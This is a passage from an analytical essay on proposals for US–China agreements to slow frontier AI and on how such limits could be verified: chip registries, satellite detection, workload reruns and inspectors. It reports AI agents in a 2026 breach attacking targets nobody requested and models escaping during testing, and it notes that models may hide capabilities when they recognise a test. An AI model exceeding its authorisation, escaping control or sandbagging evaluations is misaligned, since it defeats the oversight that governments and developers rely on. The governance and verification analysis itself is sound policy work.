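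Seven overlapping cases can't prove this. The new alarm over frontier models came at the same time as Trump's summits with Xi, and the leaders might have put AI on the agenda even without that alarm, as they did soybeans. The Bletchley summit also produced a joint warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, when China's concern about such risks was apparently still low. Shared concern therefore seems necessary only for commitments more demanding than a declaration.

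Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. They point to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, after which governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a mild test of this idea. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and two rival governments promised to set up a telephone line between them, but neither government gave up anything it valued.

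## Arguments for and against a new agreement on frontier models

For years, most calls to slow AI development came from academics and campaigners. The break-ins of summer 2026 changed that, and by September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were making similar calls, with conditions. Much of the debate about a new agreement is now about those conditions.

### The companies' calls to slow down

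On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter came out on 28 July, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week earlier.

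*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs, asks only for the tools to slow AI development, not for anyone to use them yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this distinction let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he quotes an early estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

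Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face breach, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

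1. Each company gives outside evaluators the continuous access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News reported that Altman also slowed OpenAI's development that month and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". But the White House has since recommended, in an Accord on Super Intelligence, steps similar to embedded evaluators,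 as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

In that second essay, published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition. The companies and the campaigners for a halt still want very different things, though both use the word "pause".

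### Do rivals share an interest in safety?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) argues that managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest" even for countries competing to build the best models, because many of the risks cross borders.

A country that is ahead can also gain by making its rival safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared them because an accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

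Amodei makes the best-known case for staying ahead. He argues that any American slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over China, in passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Otherwise, he argues, Chinese projects would overtake US companies, take risks that the Americans had avoided, and perhaps give China military dominance. His company, Anthropic, has published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close to the frontier. To reach the first, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on computing power and action against Chinese developers that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

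In his reply, *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capability the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers to build and use drones. He also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey whichever government is ahead. A very large American lead might also provoke the conflict it is meant to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

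Shultz disputes the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks China would take. That claim is hard to defend after the Hugging Face breach. But neither critic answers the narrower worry about a specific gap. Bauschard himself describes a case in which China could attack American infrastructure with AI that American systems could not detect, and he agrees that this would be a serious strategic advantage.

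The two sides are closer than they sound, because Amodei's own argument depends on China. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger. According to the Singapore text, open-weight models are roughly three to twelve months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, so the gap is a rough measure of how much time the American lead could provide for that work. At best, it would provide one year, the lower end of Amodei's range. Getting more would require China to slow down too, or the United States to extend its lead first, which would take time that he says is short.

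The two countries' shared interest is clearest in preventing misuse by third parties. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News they could probably agree on a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Agreeing on how to prevent loss of control is harder, because the most direct way to prevent it is to hold back the systems that both countries are competing to build.

### Would either government keep its word?

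American sceptics often point to the cyber agreement of September 2015, in which Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun the year before. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. China denied stealing anything. The agreement had no inspectors and no agreed way to establish who was behind an intrusion, so the dispute could not be settled.

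China's record on nuclear testing is better. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it has announced no tests since, though American officials have questioned activity at its test site. Like the United States, it has never ratified the treaty. China has accepted few limits on the size of its nuclear forces, so there is little evidence of how it would behave under an agreement that really constrained it.

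Chinese sceptics can point to agreements that Washington abandoned. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and accused Russia of breaking the rules. The United States can also reverse its AI policy quickly. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes how Biden's 2023 executive order told agencies to lead work on international frameworks for AI risk. Trump revoked the order fifteen months later.

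These records suggest different precautions. China's critics mainly fear that it would cheat in secret, which calls for better checks. The main worry about the United States is that it would openly withdraw after an election, which inspectors cannot prevent. A notice period would help, but it would have to be long. Three months' notice may be enough in a human rights treaty, but in frontier AI, three months could be a country's entire lead over its rivals.

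A treaty would be harder to reverse than an executive agreement, but it needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty received that majority, and a president still withdrew from it.

Arms control also gives some reason to think an agreement is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974 but did not bring it into force until 1990, partly because the Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. Bucknall and colleagues cite this Joint Verification Experiment as an example of technical cooperation between rivals that helped advance arms control. The two governments could start with a measurement without first having to trust each other's promises.

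### Does joint safety work help a rival?

A government that wants an agreement may still worry about what its experts would give away while carrying it out. Some safety techniques also improve performance. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on technical safety: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

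They then assess four areas of research against these risks. The table condenses their reasoning and combines the first two risks.

| Area | Could it advance capabilities? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about models or data centres | Mostly not, if the parties check only what they already know | Yes, if inspectors see sensitive hardware or security systems | Yes, through a hidden backdoor; developing the tools in the open would help |
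| Protocols: shared procedures and definitions | Hardly, because they record existing knowledge | Not if they stay general | Not directly, though a state may shape standards to suit itself |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possibly, because most tools have several uses | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Yes, by misusing it or tampering with it |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Yes, if testers share ways to draw out a model's full ability | Yes, in fields such as cyberattacks | Yes, if joint tests give access to the models |

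Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out the latter two. Some joint evaluations, such as testing whether a model makes false statements, would reveal little sensitive information. But a joint test of attacks on power grids might require each country to explain how its own grid works. Even a simple testing method can be useful to developers. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

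This ranking helps explain the record so far. The Network's members began with joint evaluations, one of the harder areas, and did so without China. Bessent's agenda for the SI Dialogue, which includes good practice in testing, is closer to protocols. The two governments could compare how they decide whether a model is ready for release without sharing the dangerous test questions. They could also agree on a definition of an "AI incident", which the incident channel lacks and which Bucknall and colleagues list as a possible protocol.

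The paper assesses the risks of cooperation but not how much each kind would achieve. The safest subjects may be the least useful. A general protocol, for example, may expose no secrets because experts on both sides already know everything in it.

Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic in the 2026 Singapore text, where they write that sharing much of what safety research finds often has "little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. This seems too confident for some of the priorities on their list. Two of these, harder tests of cyberattack skills and studies of how much a model helps someone make a weapon, are the kind of work that Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive. The claim is more convincing for screening orders of synthetic DNA, because refusing to supply a dangerous sequence does not improve anyone's model.

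Governments should also compare the risks of joint work with what researchers already share without government involvement. Chinese and American researchers co-write more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research. Much of what a cautious official might want to protect is already in published papers.

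### Is it too early for rules?

Amodei makes the best argument that limits can come too early. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the day could not deceive or act on their own in any coherent way. He writes that studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause would have had drawbacks and taught researchers little.

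A mistaken slowdown would also do more harm now than before. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which implies that a delay could lead to more deaths.

He thinks the argument has reversed since 2023, because current models have real faults that researchers can study and try to fix. This shows that extra time would be useful for research. It is less persuasive as a case for rules, because officials may not know enough to write a limit that would stay sensible for more than a year.

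Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, thinks people who demand more evidence misplace the burden of proof. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it at once. He therefore considers the employees' letter too soft.

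The bridge comparison illustrates the duty of care well but is weaker on the probabilities. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear and have seen many bridges fail, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of this kind, and the percentages are personal judgements. A city that closes a bridge also need not worry that a rival city will open a more dangerous one. Still, a government does not need to believe the higher figures to take the risk seriously, because even a 2% risk of losing everything would be intolerable in any other industry.

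Much of the disagreement is over imposing limits rather than preparing for them. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, does not know whether a slowdown will be necessary but thinks it would be "negligent" not to plan how to carry one out. Even someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated would find it hard to oppose such preparation, because tools to check an agreement would take time to build and governments would not have to use them.

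Some rules would not require predicting the future. According to the 2026 Singapore text, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them. Public opinion in the United States is not an obstacle either. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. However, respondents may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills, and the question did not ask whether they would accept a treaty with China.

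### Could national law do the job alone?

*America First* says that only the United States can produce a frontier model. If that is true, a new international agreement may be unnecessary, because Washington might be able to slow frontier development by itself. It would need to coordinate with China only if China would otherwise overtake the United States. A president could order a slowdown without a summit, a treaty or foreign inspectors, and the government's order against Anthropic in June showed that it can act fast.

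That order was a crude tool. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that Washington needs options between inaction and taking a model offline around the world, as it did for 18 days. Amodei has proposed some. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he asked for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He had concluded, as he explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics moves far too slowly for the technology. In November he outlined a law with five elements:

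- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its own dominance. Vance had given a similar warning about large companies at the Paris summit. But the speed limits would hold back the leading companies most, because start-ups cannot automate research they are not yet doing.

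Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety laws would barely affect America's lead. Its rough guess is that the next round of demands, for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, would add a burden of perhaps another 1%. Nobody has measured this, but even a burden several times larger would be small compared with a lead of several months.

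Alex Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objects to national rules of this kind. He responded to Amodei's June essay by arguing that restrictions must be global and must cover the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment. Amadori has a point, because a rule on deployment comes too late for a model that escapes while it is still being tested, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face breach. An American law could also cover development, as Amodei's later outline does, but it could not cover development in China.

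National law can therefore do a great deal while the lead lasts, though less about foreign open-weight models. But it gives other governments no assurance. China cannot tell from a classified American process whether US companies have slowed down, so it has no reason to slow down in return.

### The proposals and who would have to join

Proposals for something more differ mainly in how much they would restrict developers, and the more restrictive ones need more of the right countries.

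| Proposal | Main terms | Who would have to join |
|---|---|---|
| International red lines | Ban certain uses or behaviours of AI, with enforcement | The United States and China, then other countries with frontier developers |
| Scientists' unofficial dialogues | Developers prove to their governments that models will not cross red lines | Each government can begin alone; mutual enforcement needs the largest markets |
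| Shared research priorities | Joint or parallel research on safety | Laboratories and funders; no government has to sign |
| Pacing the frontier | Evaluators inside companies, then limits on the rate of progress | US companies and their government first, then China |
| A treaty to halt or cap training | No training above an agreed level until it is safe | The United States, China and every country able to host a very large data centre |
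| A coalition of middle powers | Common tests, standards and incident reports | The EU and several countries with testing institutes or a role in chipmaking |

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025 with the support of over 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, who according to the OECD included former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The supporters asked governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines with strong enforcement. With less than a month to go, no such agreement exists, and no group of governments that includes the United States and China appears to be negotiating one.

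A political agreement was easier to achieve by 2026 than a treaty, but it cannot easily provide robust enforcement. The record of the summits suggests that governments would have reached an agreement without robust enforcement.

A red line is easier to defend than a general limit on AI because it does not restrict most research. A ban on models that copy themselves without permission, for example, would not affect a company that makes translation software. But red lines are hard to define precisely enough to test. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control among the subjects that need research. Governments could have named a few forbidden behaviours by the deadline, but testers might not have been able to tell reliably when a model had crossed a line.

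### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Scientists have been more willing than their governments to be specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao took part in the Shanghai meeting.

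IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from its Beijing meeting, says developers should show convincingly that their systems will not cross red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. It also asks companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A budget share is simple to state, but a company can easily evade it by relabeling ordinary reliability work as safety research.

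IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting in September 2024, calls for emergency preparedness, a framework in which developers demonstrate that their systems are safe, and independent research on verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes an international body that would at first coordinate national authorities, and suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. The red lines from the Beijing meeting include systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves or seek power without human approval, and systems that can deceive their creators.

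These statements show that experts from rival countries can agree on fairly demanding terms. However, the statements bind no one, and the participants did not have to answer for chip exports or election results. Their governments have adopted small parts of the statements at most. Even so, unofficial talks can prepare official ones, as they did before the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, want more technical experts in such meetings to judge whether proposed checks would work. Their laboratory would help to organise the talks, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the 2024 meeting in Geneva suggests that the advice is good.

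Singapore has created a second channel for international cooperation, based on research. It held a conference on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined research plans from companies, institutes and academics, and participants revised it over several rounds. The OECD's *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the result as a significant milestone and lists researchers and policymakers among the participants.

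The second edition followed a meeting in May 2026 and had contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed. The American institute, CAISI, does not appear to be represented.

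The first edition covered three areas of research: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them in use. The second adds societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, banks and other institutions for failures that developers did not prevent. Bengio and colleagues attribute this addition to the growing number of misuse incidents and malfunctions, and to the difficulty of preventing misuse once a developer has released a model's weights. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent no more access than it needs and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

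Joint safety research is the easiest of the proposals to carry out, since laboratories in Beijing and Boston can study the same problem without a government's consent. But the proposal's contributors describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so a company can help write it and then ignore it when a competitor releases a better model.

### A treaty to halt or cap training

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international pause enforced by a treaty that China also signs, according to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The idea has spread beyond activists. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that a panellist at the New Delhi summit called for a slowdown until there is broad scientific consensus that the technology is safe.

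In principle, a treaty could halt all frontier training or cap the compute used to train any one model. A cap is easier to accept because smaller models could continue to improve. But as methods become more efficient, developers get more capability from the same compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. Each reduction would require another negotiation and affect more companies than the one before.

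A halt would do the most to prevent loss of control if it worked, but it also has the least room for error. One country outside the treaty with enough chips could become the only place where frontier development continued, and companies would have a strong reason to move there. The condition for ending the halt, "broad scientific consensus", is also a problem. If consensus never came, opponents would call the halt a permanent ban. Alternatively, a government could appoint scientists who declared that consensus had been reached.

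Supporters can answer that fewer countries are essential to an agreement than it seems. Ball thinks a mechanism for pacing AI development could begin with the United States and China alone, because many other countries would follow them. He is probably right about the early stage, since those two have most of the largest computing clusters. But the Gulf states and other countries with cheap energy would matter more once the two had stopped.

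Few people with the power to sign an agreement have shown any interest in a halt. In September, Bessent ruled out a pause by the United States, and no existing system of checks could meet Amodei's condition. Slower, partial limits have somewhat better prospects, since OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would accept them on common terms.

### A coalition of middle powers

Countries that cannot wait for the United States and China could act together. At the New Delhi panel, speakers saw a role for middle powers and considered the next 12 to 24 months critical. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo wanted an updated Singapore Consensus and better testing tools within a year, and Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo wanted lasting institutions, according to Digital Watch. Singapore published the updated consensus five months later, ahead of Teo's one-year target.

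Middle powers have three kinds of influence. They can test models, as Britain does. They can set conditions for selling in their markets, as the EU does, and IDAIS wanted more countries to do this together. Some also make things every frontier developer needs. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and Japan supplies essential materials. In theory, these three countries could refuse to supply a developer that would not accept inspection.

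The third kind of influence is the hardest to use in practice. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their defence, and all three have joined Pax Silica, whose purpose is to keep those supplies flowing to trusted partners. They have mostly used their position to support American restrictions on China. Using it against American companies to secure an AI rule would put their alliances with the United States at risk.

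Conditions on market access are more realistic. A company may accept an extra test to keep its customers in Europe, Japan and South Korea when it would not for one of them alone. But a market rule applies when a company sells a model, so Amadori's objection still holds, because the company may already have trained the model and used it internally for months. To evaluate models during that period, a coalition would need the right to send evaluators into American laboratories, which only the companies or the US government can grant. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators in. A middle power could ask to include some of its own experts, and the response would show how far the companies support international oversight.

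## Could an agreement be checked

Amodei would support a global freeze on AI development only if governments could verify it. Vice President Vance raised a similar worry when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Governments could check some kinds of agreement today, but a limit on training is among the hardest to check, and better algorithms are making it harder.

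### What a verifier would need to know

A government checking on a rival has to find out where the large clusters of AI chips are, what the chips are running, what the resulting models can do, and whether the developer's safeguards are in place. A satellite photograph might show a data centre outside Wuhan, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Even if a test shows that a model refuses to help with nerve agents, the company may be using a different model.

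*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from what developers declare about their use of chips. The verifier then checks that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden one. A cheat will try to get past whichever check is most likely to miss the violation, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

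### Finding the chips

A chip registry would follow every advanced AI chip from the factory to the data centre. The supply chain makes this plausible. As *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. But an international registry is still only a proposal, and it would have to account for millions of chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could name the owner of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others but would still be unable to account for about a million. Most of these are presumably in ordinary commercial use. China is also making more of its own chips, so a registry would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well.

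Satellites can look for data centres without the host country's permission. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip researchers often use as a unit of measurement, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is conspicuously large for the small building that houses it. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

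Electricity records can help identify data centres, because they draw power at a nearly constant rate day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the local utility has to cooperate. Looking for smaller clusters also means checking many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

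These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult.

### A worked example

Suppose an agreement forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run at the limit would take:

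10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could finish the training run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster would draw about 40 megawatts, well above the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. A developer trying to avoid detection could spread the work over a year and need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts.

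Better algorithms reduce these numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability with far fewer chips:

| When | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
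| Now | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| After one year | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| After two years | 800 | 1 megawatt |

The run would fall below 10 megawatts after about nine months, but progress may be slower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of about 3.2-fold a year (range 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed standard. At that rate, the drop would take about 14 months. Gains at the frontier may also not carry over to small clusters, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency has improved much less at small scales. The two-year figures are therefore the least certain.

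### Why compute limits wear out

A limit of 10²⁶ operations is already too high to cover many leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside the scope of regulation, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

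Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for regulating large developers. This could work in a national law, because a regulator already knows who the large developers are and can demand their records. It would be much harder to enforce between rival countries, because a 100-day run of that size needs only about 2,900 of the chips in the example and 4 megawatts of power, which a satellite could easily miss.

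Each time governments lower a limit on training compute to keep up with better algorithms, they also have to find smaller clusters. The strict limits in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. To enforce the lowest, inspectors would have to be able to find a cluster of about 290 chips.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may well have used more compute. That is a fair reading, and a compute limit may still catch the largest projects. Even so, if efficiency keeps improving, someone breaking the agreement could match this year's strongest model next year with a much smaller cluster.

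OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing the limit instead on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

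Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new systems. These are closer to what governments worry about than a count of computing operations. But a rival could check the results only with access to the company, while it can find at least some computing clusters from outside.

### Seeing what the chips run

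Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they still have to find out what it is used for. Security features built into the chips could record this. Baker and colleagues think these features would give the clearest view, but each government would have to trust the other's chip suppliers, and developers might have to replace older chips.

Devices beside the chips avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and a sensor measures the chips' power use. The verifier can then rerun parts of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust, and compare the results.

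Rerunning a small sample of a developer's log could be enough. Suppose 1% of the log's segments are false and a rerun always exposes a false one. The chance of catching at least one in *n* randomly chosen segments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 34% for 41 segments, just above the one-third needed in the simple game between two racing governments, and 95% for 300. Cheating inside a declared data centre could become risky, which would make hidden clusters more attractive.

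Engineers have built early versions of these devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the company's pilot system, which uses network taps and reruns on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site at Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and its pilot is much smaller than a cluster of 29,000 chips.

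*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another design, which records everything that enters or leaves a cluster so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The design does not cover undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating party could bypass devices on or beside the chips until engineers have made substantial progress.

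The state of verification tools affects what governments could agree to now. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks better tools would let the data centres reopen. This is a good reason to build the tools early, since a government will be more willing to stop training if it does not also have to switch off the AI services its hospitals and banks use.

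### Inspectors and insiders

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as currently deployable, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector could miss a forbidden training run that starts the day after a visit.

Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that records of chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A government that fears this will allow less access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes testing in advance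 what each method reveals and letting the inspected side see what inspectors collect and keep.

Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in Shenzhen who told Washington about a secret cluster would take a serious risk, as would an American who told Beijing about a classified project.

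Insiders matter most for checking research on algorithms, which inspectors cannot find by counting chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict this research too, because better algorithms could undo the limits on compute. He lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and he says some may be undesirable. A small group can work out an idea on paper, leaving little for an inspector to find.

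### Testing models and their safeguards

Government institutes already know a good deal about testing what a model can do. For an international check, they would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. The developer would want to keep its model secret, and the testers would want to protect their questions about weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both governments have verified and that can run computations without exposing either side's secrets. Nobody appears to have built one for this purpose. Even in such a data centre, a model that recognised the test might hide what it can do.

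Safeguards are harder to check than capabilities because a company can change them in minutes. An inspector could watch a filter block a dangerous request in the morning, and the company could switch the filter off that afternoon. Evaluators who stay inside the company are more likely to notice. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the evaluators it has promised to admit will come from several organisations, verify its safety practices and report incidents. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to let each other's officials do this job, so they might have to rely on evaluators from a third country.

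### Models that anyone can download

A limit on training does little about a model whose weights are already public. Users can train it further on their own chips for much less than training a new model would cost. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison caps this further training at 10²³ operations, which about 30 of the chips in the example could perform in 100 days. Baker and colleagues study the use of thousands of chips over several months and mostly leave out activity on this smaller scale.

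Publishing a model's weights is the easiest violation to detect, because everyone can see it, but no inspector can undo it. An agreement would therefore have to cover the decision to release a model and require testing beforehand, though neither government has much reason to limit releases. If open models remained three to twelve months behind the frontier, a limit that did not cover releases would also lose much of its value within about a year.

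### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

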